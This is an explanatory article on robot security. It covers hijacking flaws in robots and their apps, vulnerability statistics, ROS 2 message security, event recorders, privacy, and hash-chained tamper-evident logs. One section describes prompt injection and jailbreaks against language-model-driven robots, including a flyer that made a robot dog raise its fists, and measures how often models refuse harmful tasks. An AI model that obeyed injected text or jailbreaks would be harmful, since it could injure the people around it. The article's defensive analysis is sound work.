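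A robot's maker may protect the robot but neglect the phone that controls it. According to a vulnerability record from the security company Intruder, the Go2's Android app kept the owner's custom programs in a file on the phone, and the robot ran whatever the app sent without checking whether anyone had changed it. Someone with access to the phone could substitute their own program, so that the robot made a different movement when the owner pressed the usual button.

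The Vision 60 from Ghost Robotics, a rugged four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams, shows how much a robot's security can depend on its app. In July 2026, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) announced three serious flaws in version 5.5.0 of the app. An INCIBE advisory (2025) had reported three others, one of them critical, nine months earlier.

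The worst of the new flaws was a missing login. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026), anyone connected to the robot's own Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, drive it, change its sensor settings and trigger its emergency stop. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12990* (2026) describes another flaw, which let someone with a modified app join while the real operator was working, see the video and partly control the robot unnoticed. The last flaw, in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026), was that messages between the app and the robot had no protection against tampering. An attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., prevent them from taking back control.

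An attacker who cuts the link between the app and the robot also disables the app's stop button, because the stop command travels over that link. A stop command sent over a separate radio channel would still work, as would a physical button on the robot if someone could safely reach it.

Shark's flaw exposed far more machines than the Vision 60's did, and an intruder did not need to be near them. An intruder had to get onto the Vision 60's Wi-Fi, but would then control a machine that could knock someone over. SharkNinja could repair its cloud service on its own, whereas INCIBE's advisory listed no solution for the Vision 60.

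INCIBE gave the missing login a severity score of 8.7 out of 10. That base score reflects the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system itself. A fixed security camera with the same flaw could receive the same score, so buyers cannot use the number to judge how badly a robot might hurt someone.

### How common the flaws are

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a database of published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported the group's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November.

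| Records | Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assessed records (1,134) | Open to attack over a network or from nearby | 897 | 79.1% |
| Robot records (255) | Open to attack over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| Robot records (255) | Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| Robot records (255) | Could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 | 31.8% |

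Only eight of the 1,134 required an attacker to touch the hardware. The other 229 presumably required some access to the machine's software first, such as a user account or a program already running on it.

The 79 per cent covers drones and AI software as well as robots, and it includes both attacks over a network and attacks that work only from close by. All the percentages describe published flaws, so they are a poor guide to how many robots in use are vulnerable. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its machines are available and cheap. An expensive surgical robot with no published flaws may be secure, or it may not have been tested.

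Half the robot records contain confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90 per cent for AI software, though some robot makers may have repaired flaws without announcing it. Another likely reason for the gap is that a robot's owner often has to install the repair. In 2026, Universal Robots, which makes robotic arms that work alongside people, released a patch for a flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* points out that the patch does nothing until a factory installs it. The US authorities had received no reports of attacks using the flaw.

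VicOne, a security company, helped build the database. It may also have closer ties to the group, because a profile on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, names researchers from VicOne's laboratory as the organisers of the Robotic Hacking Village. VicOne sells security testing to robot makers, according to The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026), so it gains when buyers worry about hijacked robots. This interest matters mainly for the 81 flaws rated as physically dangerous, because the group made those ratings itself and stresses that they are not proven attacks. It matters little for the count of flaws, which anyone can look up.

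### Finding flaws with AI

Breaking into a robot used to require someone who understood both computer security and robotics. In March 2026, Alias Robotics and a researcher from the security firm IOActive reported in *Cybersecurity AI: Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era* that an AI tool had helped find 38 flaws in a robotic lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. The researcher wrote in a post for IOActive (2026) that the tool started with only the name of each product and access to the product, without documentation or earlier research.

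He concluded that the barrier of specialist knowledge "no longer exists". The study shows only that the tool, which Alias Robotics built, finds flaws when people who know robot security run it. Testing his conclusion would require giving the tool to people without that training and comparing them with a group that worked without it. Both firms also sell security services, which are easier to sell if attacks have become easy.

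Azdoufal's experience with the Romo suggests the same thing, and he had nothing to sell. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how his vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. But he was a software engineer, and he succeeded mostly because of the server's mistake.

Makers can run the same tools on their own products before release. If they don't, outsiders may use the tools to find flaws more easily and before the makers do. Outsiders also have years to search if a robot stays in service without updates.

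### Misdirecting robots that use language models

Some robots use a language model, or a related model that also processes images, to choose their actions. An outsider may be able to redirect such a robot without breaking into its systems. The model receives the operator's instructions together with whatever the microphone and camera pick up, and it can treat a passer-by's speech or the text on a poster as further instructions. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

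The vendor VicOne used a robot dog at a 2026 conference in Taiwan to show that printed text can change a robot's action. Its researchers had trained the dog's model to make a heart shape when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and to raise its fists when it saw a picture of a boxer. When they put a flyer with bold words about combat in front of the woman's picture, the dog raised its fists, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. VicOne had trained the model itself, and the demonstration does not show how often a poster in a hospital corridor would have the same effect.

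The person giving a robot orders can also be the attacker. In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania built a program that wrote deceptive requests for three robot systems, including a Go2 and a self-driving model. *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, from Penn's ASSET Center, reports that the program misdirected all three, even where the researchers could not see the system's internal code.

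Models have improved since then, but unevenly. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published a comparison of leading models working as software agents. Attackers who had up to 15 attempts to slip in an instruction succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A robot's maker can therefore greatly reduce the risk by choosing a more resistant model.

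Even the best result leaves a robot in a public place exposed. Suppose 30 separate attackers each have the same 2.3 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.023)³⁰ ≈ 0.50.

The attempts would not be fully independent, and Gray Swan did not test robots. But a delivery robot may pass far more than 30 people in a day, so the number of attempts over a year would matter even if very few of those people were hostile.

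Another possible defence is for the model to refuse dangerous actions. Robocurve's RoboHarm test, published in September 2026, put three AI models in control of real two-armed robots and asked them to do five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and that 20 of those refusals came from one model declining one task. The models did not necessarily complete the task in the other trials, since a robot can also fail through clumsiness. But with only two refusals across all other combinations of model and task, refusals are too rare to rely on.

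The independent stop circuit described earlier is stronger protection because words on a poster have no effect on it. But it cannot catch some harmful actions, such as bringing a patient the wrong medicine at a safe speed. Catching that error requires a second check that compares the action with the prescription.

### Securing messages in ROS 2

ROS 2 can protect the messages between a robot's programs by checking who each program is, what it may send or receive, and whether anyone has altered a message on the way. It usually carries these messages over DDS, a communication standard with a security extension.

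Each program, or group of programs, receives a certificate signed by an authority that the robot's developer controls. Programs present their certificates before they exchange data. A signed permissions file lists the topics each may publish or subscribe to. For example, the route planner may publish speed commands, while the camera program may publish only pictures. This prevents a stranger's laptop from exchanging data with the programs without a certificate, and a hijacked camera program from publishing speed commands.

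To protect the messages themselves, two programs that have verified each other set up a secret key *k*. For each message *m*, the sender computes a short tag

*t* = MAC(*k*, *m*)

and sends it along with the message. MAC stands for message authentication code. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if its own tag differs. Changing a speed from 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second would change the correct tag, and an intruder without the key could not compute the new one. Developers can also encrypt the contents, so that someone listening in cannot watch the camera.

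ROS 2 comes with these protections switched off, and turning them on adds data and processing. A standard speed command holds six eight-byte numbers, or 48 bytes, so a 16-byte tag makes it a third larger. The tag barely enlarges a one-megabyte camera picture, but at 30 pictures a second the processor has to run 30 megabytes through the tag calculation every second, and each receiving program has to do the same.

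In the earlier example, a person and a robot approached each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second. If the security calculations added 10 milliseconds to the robot's reaction time, the robot would need only another 2.6 centimetres of separation.

Administration is probably the greater burden. Someone has to issue the certificates, replace them before they expire and update the permissions whenever a program changes. Developers can generate a draft of the permissions from a running robot, but the draft will omit any topic that the robot uses only in an emergency. If the emergency-stop program lacks permission to publish, the security system will block the stop command. An event recorder also needs its own certificate and permissions, or it will not record the protected topics.

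ROS 2 security can confirm that the planner sent a command, but not that the command was sensible. An intruder with root access can usually read the keys and send messages under the planner's identity. The security software can also contain mistakes. In 2023, Alias Robotics recorded flaws in how some DDS implementations verified the chain of signatures behind a certificate. ROS 2 security would make it much harder for a stranger on the network to plant a command like the one on the Go2, but it would have done little about a cloud service that gave away a robot's key.

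### What a takeover leaves behind

An investigator looking for a takeover has to look in several places, because the robot's own log often holds only part of the evidence.

| Way in | Traces that may remain | What may look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless setup | An unfamiliar Bluetooth connection, a changed Wi-Fi network, new files, unexpected outgoing connections | Movement commands from the robot's own software |
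| Cloud account | The account or certificate, network address and target robot, in the provider's log | A command arriving from the maker's server |
| Internal messages | An extra program publishing on a topic, or more commands than the planner sent | Correctly formed speed commands |
| Operator's app | Two sessions at once, a sudden disconnection, an altered program | The operator pressing a familiar button |
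| Text or speech | The camera picture or sound recording from just before the action | An action chosen by the robot's own model |

In *Critical Active Exploitation Alert*, the security firm Rescana suggests traces to look for after an attack on a G1. Most of the traces for wireless setup match these. Despite its title, the post reports no attacks on a G1 outside a test.

Some of these traces appear only when records are compared. Suppose a delivery robot's planner publishes ten speed commands a second, and the recorder stored twenty a second just before a collision. Each command may look ordinary, but the planner cannot have sent them all. The recording would reveal this only if it included every command, along with the planner's output. Because publishing in ROS 2 is anonymous by design, a log of the topic alone may not identify where the extra commands came from.

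In the Shark case, the intruder would have presented a genuine certificate. The vacuum's own record might show only that a valid command had arrived from the cloud, so an investigator who had only the vacuum would have no reason to suspect anything. The provider's log could show that the certificate belonged to a different vacuum, if the provider had kept both vacuums' identities long enough.

A stolen password is harder still to spot. If someone uses a pharmacist's account to send a robot down the wrong corridor, the log will correctly record the account, the time and the destination, but not who was typing. The network address or the hospital's staff rota, neither of which is stored in the robot, might show that the pharmacist was elsewhere.

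When an outsider misdirects a robot's model, an investigator may find no intrusion, because every login is genuine, every message comes from the right program, and the model itself generated the action. If the recorder kept the action but discarded the camera image, the investigator would see a robot that raised its arm for no apparent reason, and might blame a software fault.

An intruder with root access could also alter or erase the robot's log, so a log that shows no intrusion is weak evidence that nobody hijacked the robot.

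## What an event recorder stores

Investigators can check whether a robot's planner sent a speed command only if the robot stored both the command and the planner's output, so someone has to choose what to record before an accident. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously store the robot's sensor readings and internal state. They argued that without this transparency the public was unlikely to trust robots.

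The ethical black box is called "ethical" because its inventors think it irresponsible to deploy a robot without one. The box itself makes no ethical decisions, as Kunze, Gunes and colleagues explain in *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering*.

In a post for bidt, a Bavarian research institute, Jirotka wrote that if a care robot malfunctions today, its user depends on the maker's goodwill to find out why, and the maker may not have the tools to investigate. She added that an event recorder improves safety only as part of an investigation that also draws on witnesses and experts.

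### The aircraft comparison

Larger aircraft began carrying flight data recorders in 1958. The first ones stored the time, navigation data, the positions of the control surfaces and the pilots' control inputs. Later models added sensor data, the condition of components and the autopilot's settings. A modern recorder stores more than 1,000 parameters.

Winfield and colleagues wanted robot event recorders to share three features with those in aircraft and cars: a rugged casing, a time stamp on every record, and a limited memory in which new data replaces the oldest. An aircraft recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds.

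The comparison with flight recorders is weaker for the data itself. Most flight parameters are single numbers, and storing a thousand four-byte numbers every second would take only about 14 megabytes an hour, much less than a robot's camera produces. Robots also vary more than airliners do, from lawnmowers to humanoids, so one list of parameters will not suit them all. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) therefore predicts different recorder standards for different uses, with a single mandatory standard for driverless cars.

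### The draft standard, field by field

The 2022 draft by Winfield and colleagues covers social robots, which are designed to interact with people. It specifies a software module that accepts data from the robot and sends nothing back, so recording cannot interfere with the robot's behaviour.

The module keeps one record of the robot's identity, one inventory of what is in memory, and as many records of the robot's operation as will fit. The inventory gives the times of the oldest and newest records, so an investigator can see immediately whether the records go back as far as the accident.

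| Subject | Fields | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Robot's name and maker, contact details of a responsible person, recorder's name and version | Yes |
| Identity | Robot's version and serial number, operator | No |
| Time | Recorder's date and time, robot's own time | Yes |
| Sensors | Touch, infrared, line-following, gyroscope, accelerometer, temperature, sound clips, camera stills | No |
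| Robot's condition | Battery level, Wi-Fi connection and signal strength | No |
| Actuators | Value demanded of each motor, value it actually reached | No |
| Commands and decisions | Text of a user's command and the robot's reply, a decision code with a reason | No |

Among the identity fields, the robot's serial number is optional. A hospital with three robots of the same model could therefore comply without storing any serial numbers, and might then struggle to match a detached memory card to the robot that hit someone. The operator's name is also optional, although the contact details of the responsible person may reveal it.

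The draft requires each record to include both the robot's time and the recorder's, because the two clocks may differ. If the robot's clock is three seconds fast, an investigator can see the difference within a single record and correct the robot's other logs. But the draft's sample record omits the robot's time. In another example, a command to halt and a later command to run have the same time stamp. These look like slips in a first draft, but an investigator who found matching time stamps on those commands in a real log could not tell how long the robot had stood still.

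The sensor fields suit small research robots, with no standard field for lidar or for the robot's position in the building. Two years earlier, Winfield and colleagues had listed position among the data a recorder should store for Pepper, a humanoid with 25 sensors and 20 motors. They also wanted it to store both the raw sound of a spoken command and the text that the robot's speech recogniser produced from it. Comparing the two would show whether the robot had misheard.

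Makers can store lidar and position data in a field they define themselves. But outsiders would then need the maker's documentation to read the data, a dependence that a common format is supposed to reduce.

The actuator fields record both the joint angle the software demanded and the actual angle. Suppose a humanoid's leg swings into a child. If the two angles rose together, the software commanded the kick. If the leg moved while the demanded angle stayed at zero, someone may have pushed it, or the motor or its sensor may have failed.

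A decision record contains a four-digit code and, if available, a reason. In the draft's example, code 20 means the robot is turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right, and the stored reason is "obstacle detected". Each maker or operator assigns its own codes, so an investigator also needs the list of codes in use when the record was made.

Only the size, the times and a checksum are compulsory in the operational records. A checksum is a short number computed from the record. It reveals accidental damage but gives little protection against someone who deliberately alters the record and recalculates the number. Because the other fields are optional, a recorder could comply while storing nothing about what the robot sensed or did. Winfield and colleagues had a good reason to keep the sensor fields optional, since many robots have no microphone or gyroscope. A later draft could solve the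 problem by requiring each field whenever the robot has the corresponding part.

### What the team built and whether the draft has advanced

Winfield wrote the first software recorder for the e-puck, a small research robot with two driven wheels. According to Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), the recorder stores two motor values, eight infrared readings, the battery level and a decision code. He wanted most of the program to work on any robot. For each new model, a developer would have to supply only the list of data and a function that fetches it.

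The team also built and tested a recorder for another robot, MIRO, and presented the draft to British parliamentarians and robotics experts at a meeting described on the Responsible Technology Institute's website. In *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Robohub, 2022), Winfield called the draft incomplete because it specified only the data and its format, and he promised further versions. None appears to have followed, and the team's paper on the exoskeleton accident still cited the 2022 draft two and a half years later.

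A small computer in the exoskeleton sent its readings over Bluetooth to a laptop, which saved them in a file, so the recorder lacked the protection of a rugged box. The test also exposed a weakness in the format, because a recorder fault could have produced the same zeros as the suit's loss of power. Winfield and colleagues recommended adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working.

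The recorders on the e-puck and the exoskeleton each stored twelve values at a time. A hospital robot with a camera and a laser scanner produces far more.

### How much data a robot produces

At the University of León, Fernández-Becerra and colleagues measured the messages from a mobile robot as it drove through a simulated hospital. They chose topics that would let someone reproduce the robot's navigation, and published the average rate and size of the messages on each. Multiplying the two gives the bytes per second, and multiplying again by 3,600 gives the bytes per hour. For the camera:

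25.57 × 1,037,111 × 3,600 ≈ 95.5 billion bytes, or 95.5 gigabytes (GB).

| Topic | Messages per second | Bytes per message | GB per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera pictures | 25.57 | 1,037,111 | 95.5 |
| Map of obstacles across the building | 0.50 | 996,147 | 1.79 |
| Laser scans | 47.17 | 8,846 | 1.50 |
| Positions of the robot's parts relative to each other and the map | 387.28 | 195 | 0.27 |
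| Movement estimated from sensors | 92.95 | 780 | 0.26 |
| Speed commands | 18.15 | 147 | 0.01 |
| Steps in the robot's decision program | 2.74 | 313 | 0.003 |
| Five other topics, including position and planned path | 5.50 | varies | 0.05 |
| **Total** | | | **99.4** |

The camera accounts for 96 per cent of the data, and everything else takes up about 3.9 GB an hour. Speed commands and decisions, which an investigator would probably want first, together take up less than 13 MB an hour.

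A real robot could produce more data than this simulated one, for instance if it had several cameras or took higher-resolution pictures. Compressing the pictures to a tenth of their size would reduce the total to about 13 GB an hour, but it would lose some detail and use some of the robot's processing power.

### What a designer gains and loses by storing less

Suppose the recorder has a terabyte of memory, or 1,000 GB, and overwrites the oldest data when it is full.

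| What the recorder keeps, without compression | GB per hour | Time until overwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 99.4 | 10 hours |
| One picture a second, all other topics in full | 7.6 | 5.5 days |
| One picture every 10 seconds, all other topics in full | 4.3 | 9.8 days |
| No pictures, all other topics in full | 3.9 | 10.7 days |
| Only speed commands, decisions and the five other small topics | 0.06 | 23 months |
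| One minute of everything around each trigger, 10 triggers a day | 0.7 | 60 days |

**Lower rates** for the camera save a lot of space. Going from 25 pictures a second to one lets the memory hold more than five days of recording instead of 10 hours. Going further, to one every 10 seconds, adds only about four days, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 metres between pictures. A child could step out from behind a trolley, be hit and fall between one picture and the next.

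For speed commands, a lower rate saves almost nothing and can hide an intruder's extra commands, which show up only in a complete count.

The draft standard's suggested defaults are a picture every 10 seconds and a record of movements and short-range sensor data every 2 seconds. These may suit a slow toy, but they are much too coarse for a humanoid near a crowd. In the earlier example of a robot meeting a pedestrian, the robot took 0.4 seconds to react and stop, so there is a 20 per cent chance that a movement and sensor record falls within that time. A spinning kick could also begin and end between two records.

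Overwriting keeps the cost of memory fixed, but it sets a deadline for reporting an accident. A delivery robot might knock a visitor over on Friday afternoon, and the hospital might not hear of it until Monday morning. If the robot stored everything and kept working, it would have overwritten its record of the collision by Saturday. Staff therefore need a way to lock the memory, and they need to know to use it.

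Investigating a takeover may require much older records than investigating a collision. If an intruder plants code of the kind that the Unitree Go2 accepted, and it makes the robot kick someone weeks later, the recorder might still have data on the kick when the investigator arrives but not on the break-in. A designer can deal with this by keeping some kinds of data longer than others. A year of the small topics in the table takes about half a terabyte, and records of logins and software changes should add little.

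**Saving around a trigger** preserves detail at the moments that seem to matter. The recorder always keeps the last 30 seconds of data in temporary memory. When a trigger occurs, it saves those 30 seconds and the next 30, about 1.7 GB in total. Possible triggers include a jolt, an emergency stop or someone coming closer than the minimum separation.

The trigger can miss events because it often depends on the sensors that may have failed. If a robot does not detect a child, it cannot register that she came too close, and a light blow may not jolt it enough to set off the trigger. A collision trigger would also have saved nothing when the humanoid in Macau frightened a woman without touching her. A more sensitive trigger would catch more of these events, but 200 false alarms a day in a busy corridor would take up about 330 GB. A button that lets staff or bystanders save the last few minutes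 would help with events the robot does not notice.

Besides storage, detailed logging requires computing power and usually slows the robot, as Rodríguez-Lera, González-Santamarta and colleagues warn in *Towards explainability in robotics*. They compare full logging, meant for limited periods, with an adapted mode that collects only critical data from selected components. If recording added a tenth of a second to the robot's reaction time in the pedestrian example, the robot would need another 26 centimetres of separation to remain safe.

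The best compromise for most robots is probably to store every command and decision for months, laser scans for days, and pictures at full rate around a trigger and one a second otherwise, though this would still leave some questions unanswered.

### What the record misses

A stored reason such as "obstacle detected" makes sense when a programmer wrote a rule for avoiding obstacles. A learned model turns a picture into an action using millions or billions of numerical settings, none of which corresponds to a reason in words. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* claims that recording a robot's internal states would let an investigator discover "exactly why" it made a wrong decision. This is plausible for the explicit ethical reasoning program the paper discusses, but with a learned model, an investigator could have a record of every internal number and still not know why the robot raised its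 arm.

Investigators can feed the stored picture back into the model and see whether it chooses the same action. They can also change the picture, perhaps by removing a poster, and try again. Both tests require the exact model that was running, its instructions and any random numbers it used. The draft has no field for a model's version, and it allows only one identity record. If the maker updates the robot after an accident and the recorder overwrites that record, the version that was running at the time may be lost. Storing the version again after every update would take negligible memory.

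The draft also has a field for the text of a remote command but none for its sender, so "halt" looks the same whether it came from a nurse, a remote operator or an intruder. The Wi-Fi field shows whether the robot was connected and how strong the signal was, but not which network it was on. If an intruder moved the robot onto their own network, the only trace in that field might be a brief disconnection.

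Rodríguez-Lera and colleagues describe this kind of gap formally. They define two functions, one for an event *e* inside the system and one for a behaviour *b* that people can observe:

α(*e*) = the recorded facts, from the robot's components, that caused *e*

β(*b*) = the events that triggered *b*

A "perfect" mapping includes every cause. For a robot that swerves, β might return "new path chosen", and α might trace that event to a laser reading. If an online service chose the path, the robot's record may show only that a reply arrived. The mapping is then incomplete, and the missing facts are on another company's computer, if that company kept them.

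A recorder also stores nothing about events the robot's sensors did not detect. If someone shoves a robot from behind, a forward-facing camera will miss it, though the accelerometer may register the jolt. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fictional accident. An elderly woman, Rose, falls from a chair in her kitchen, and her care robot does not raise the alarm. Its recorder holds 24 hours of data, including where she and other people were in the flat, but no entry for the fall. Disinfectant had probably damaged the robot's sensors, and the robot had kept losing its connection to the sensors in her home. The record helps to explain why no alarm sounded, but the investigators learn only from Rose that she fell from a chair.

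### People who never agreed to be recorded

Rose's recorder followed her around her home for a full day but missed the event it was meant to help explain. It intruded on her and on the cleaner who visited that day, without a certain benefit to either of them.

A hospital robot's recorder may store pictures of a patient being washed, a visitor crying or a nurse taking a break. At one picture a second, it stores 28,800 pictures in an eight-hour shift, and few of the people in them will have agreed to appear or even know that the robot keeps them. The aircraft comparison is of little help with this privacy problem, because a flight data recorder mostly stores data about the aircraft, and the pilots accept it as part of a job they chose.

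Removing the camera does not fully protect privacy. A laser scan contains no faces, but in the home of someone who lives alone, it can show when she gets up at night and how steadily she walks. Winfield and colleagues list violations of privacy and dignity among the harms that social robots can cause, so a recorder meant to help investigate harm could also cause it.

One way to protect privacy is to keep the data on the robot. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues process their recordings locally and send out only hashes, short fingerprints from which nobody can practically recover a picture. This prevents the maker from building a central archive of recordings from people's homes. But an intruder with full control of the robot could get days of past recordings from its memory, as well as the live camera feed. Local storage also leaves the data with the operator, so it does not address a nurse's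 worry that her employer will use the recordings to monitor her. The researchers tested their system in simulation, without real patients or staff.

Short retention protects the privacy of people in the corridor and limits how much anyone can steal or misuse. But it brings back the Friday-to-Monday problem, because a recorder that deletes pictures after a day also deletes evidence of an operator's negligence. Saving pictures only around triggers discards most ordinary scenes but keeps the most sensitive ones, such as a patient falling in a bathroom, if the robot detects the fall.

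Restricting access is the most promising of the three replies because it preserves the evidence without letting everyone see it. Kunze and colleagues propose a system that answers questions about a robot's records by searching only the data appropriate for the person asking. For example, a ward manager could ask which route the robot took without learning which patient it passed. But anyone who can copy the underlying files can bypass the system, unless the operator encrypts the files and gives the key to someone else, such as an independent investigator.

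There will also be pressure to loosen the restrictions. Winfield and colleagues promote recorders partly because designers and operators can use the data to find faults and improve the robot, so makers have a reason to look at recordings every week, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Reserving pictures for accident investigations would protect bystanders better, but it would remove one reason for makers to install a recorder.

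None of these measures obtains the bystanders' consent either. With a notice on the robot, they would at least know about the recording, but a patient who cannot leave her bed has no practical way to refuse it.

A designer could reduce the intrusion further by storing what the vision software detected, such as "person, 1.2 metres, left", and deleting the picture. That text would be enough for most of what a robot passes in a day. But it would omit anyone the software missed, as may have happened when the dancing robot in Shaanxi hit a child. In such a case, only the picture could show that someone was standing there.

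## How the record is protected against alteration

A stored picture helps an investigator only if nobody has replaced or deleted it, and several people may have a reason to do so. An intruder with root access can erase the traces of a break-in, which Fernández-Becerra and colleagues describe as common practice among attackers. A hospital whose robot has broken a visitor's wrist might lower the speeds in the log. The robot's maker might hand over the driving data but leave out the record of a faulty update. *Black Block Recorder* (White, Caiazza and colleagues, 2019) also covers collusion between a robot and its maker. A maker that still controls the robot's software and keys could have the robot shorten or rewrite its log after an accident.

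The hospital usually has no motive to change the record until someone gets hurt, so a method that secures the record within a minute leaves the hospital little opportunity to alter it. An intruder, however, may already have access to the robot's systems when the recording begins.

Encrypting the disk keeps strangers out, but the hospital or the maker will have the password. Most of the methods below therefore aim to make a log *tamper-evident*, meaning that an outsider can detect changes. They don't prevent changes, and they can't restore deleted files.

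### How a hash chain works

The hash function SHA-256 turns any amount of data into a 256-bit fingerprint, called a hash. Changing a single character of the data produces a completely different hash. If a recorder stored a separate hash beside each message, someone could still delete a message together with its hash. A hash chain protects against this by making each hash depend on the one before it.

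The chain that Fernández-Becerra and colleagues use starts from random data:

*h*₀ = SHA-256(32 random bytes)

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ Msgᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means that the recorder joins the previous hash and the new message end to end before hashing them. The random start gives different hashes to two recordings that begin with the same message, so someone who sees only the hashes cannot tell that the recordings begin the same way.

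Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, but a toy rule with three-digit hashes works the same way. The rule multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds 13 times the speed in tenths of a metre per second, and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the chain starts at 482 and the robot records three speed commands. After an accident, an employee changes the second from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second.

| Message | Original speed | Original hash | Speed after the edit | Recomputed hash |
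|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 482 | | 482 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 439 | 0.5 | 439 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 268 | 0.5 | 138 |
| 3 | 0 | 876 | 0 | 966 |

The original second hash comes from 7 × 439 + 13 × 15 = 3,268, and the edited one from 7 × 439 + 13 × 5 = 3,138. The third message is the same in both versions, but its hash changes from 876 to 966 because the calculation includes the previous hash. Anyone who knows that the chain should end in 876 can tell that something earlier has changed.

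The toy rule has only 1,000 possible results, so a forger could quickly find another message that gives 268. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same result.

*Traceable World State* (2026) describes a robot event log built this way. Each record contains its position in the sequence, the previous record's hash and its own hash. The program that reads the log checks every record before it returns any data, stops at the first invalid line and reports the line number and the cause. In the toy example, the program would stop at the second message, where the stored hash is 268 and the recomputed one is 138.

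The program that writes the log rechecks the whole chain before adding each record. This is reasonable for occasional events but would not suit the León robot, whose topics together carry about 580 messages a second. After an hour, each addition would require checking about two million earlier records.

### Why someone else must hold a hash

The employee in the example made the mistake of leaving the old hashes in the file. The rule for computing them is not secret, so the employee could have replaced 268 and 876 with 138 and 966, and the edited log would then pass every check. The employee could also have deleted the last message, because the first two messages still form a valid chain.

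This is why *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a record-keeping tool for AI-assisted work, puts it too strongly when it states that a single file and a checking program are enough for a reviewer to detect tampering. They are enough to detect a careless edit, but *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposed defence for robots controlled by language models, acknowledges that chaining alone does not stop an attacker from deleting the whole log or replacing it with a new chain.

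The recorder can sign the latest hash with a private key, a secret number that only the recorder should have. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature. An intruder who copied the log but not the key could not sign a replacement. But if the hospital or the maker controls the key, it can sign a false log. A signature alone also does not prove the date of signing.

*Anchoring* deals with both problems. The recorder sends the latest hash to someone the log's owner does not control, who stores it with its time of arrival. In the toy example, an outside body that had received 876 before the accident came to light would expose the edited log, even if the employee had recomputed the hashes correctly. A single anchored hash covers every message before it in the chain. The recorder should also send the number of records, so that investigators know how many the log should contain.

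How often the recorder anchors determines how much of the record someone can rewrite. If it anchors every 10 minutes and the robot injures a visitor four minutes after the last anchor, someone who controls the recorder has six minutes to change the record of the accident. A manager who first hears about the accident the next day is too late to change it, but an intruder's program could do so at once. *AuthGuard-R* suggests anchoring at the end of each mission for a simulator, and after every privileged action where the risk is high. For a robot among people, an emergency stop or a jolt should also trigger an anchor.

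Anchoring requires a network connection, which a robot may lose in a lift. The recorder can keep building its chain and anchor the latest hash when the connection returns, but the new records are unprotected until then. If the outside body expects a hash every minute, investigators can see from a gap which period to treat with caution.

### The León recorder

Fernández-Becerra and colleagues record their hashes on Ethereum, a public *blockchain*. A blockchain is a hash chain made of blocks of transactions. Many computers hold copies and follow the same rules for adding a block, so no single owner can recompute the chain unnoticed. Ethereum also runs *smart contracts*, programs that all the network's computers execute in the same way.

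The León recorder subscribes to a robot's ROS 2 topics and saves the messages in a file. It computes chained hashes for selected messages and collects them until they fill a transaction, which it signs and sends to a smart contract. When recording stops, it sends any remaining hashes. The contract accepts hashes only from the account that owns it and stores each hash with its block number.

To check a file, a second program rebuilds the chain from the messages. Anyone can then query the contract to see whether it holds a particular hash and in which block. Investigators need to look at the block number too, because the contract's owner could invent a recording after an accident and store its hashes then. The contract would hold these hashes, but their blocks would date from after the accident.

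The researchers tested the recorder on a simulated RB-1, a wheeled robot, in a model of a hospital. In the simplest scenario, the robot drove to three points with nothing in its way. In another, an obstacle forced it to find a new route to the second point. In the hardest, a further obstacle blocked the only door to the first point, and the robot abandoned that goal.

The experiment compared six recording methods. One saved the messages without any hashes. Four hashed one message in every 10, 25, 50 and 100, respectively. The last set a different interval for each topic, hashing a larger share of the messages on slow topics than on fast ones. Each method was run six times in each of three scenarios, for a total of 108 runs.

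The recorder sometimes failed to save messages, and more frequent hashing made this worse.

| Method | Messages missing from the file |
|---|---|
| One hash per 100 messages | Under 5% compared with unprotected recording, even on topics above 300 messages a second |
| One hash per 50 messages | Under 10% on each topic |
| Interval set by topic | Under 10% on each topic |
| One hash per 25 messages | A larger loss overall, particularly on topics above 100 messages a second |
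| One hash per 10 messages | Sometimes over 30% on topics near or above 100 messages a second |

A measure meant to stop people from removing evidence later can cause the recorder to miss messages, and hashing cannot recover messages that were never recorded.

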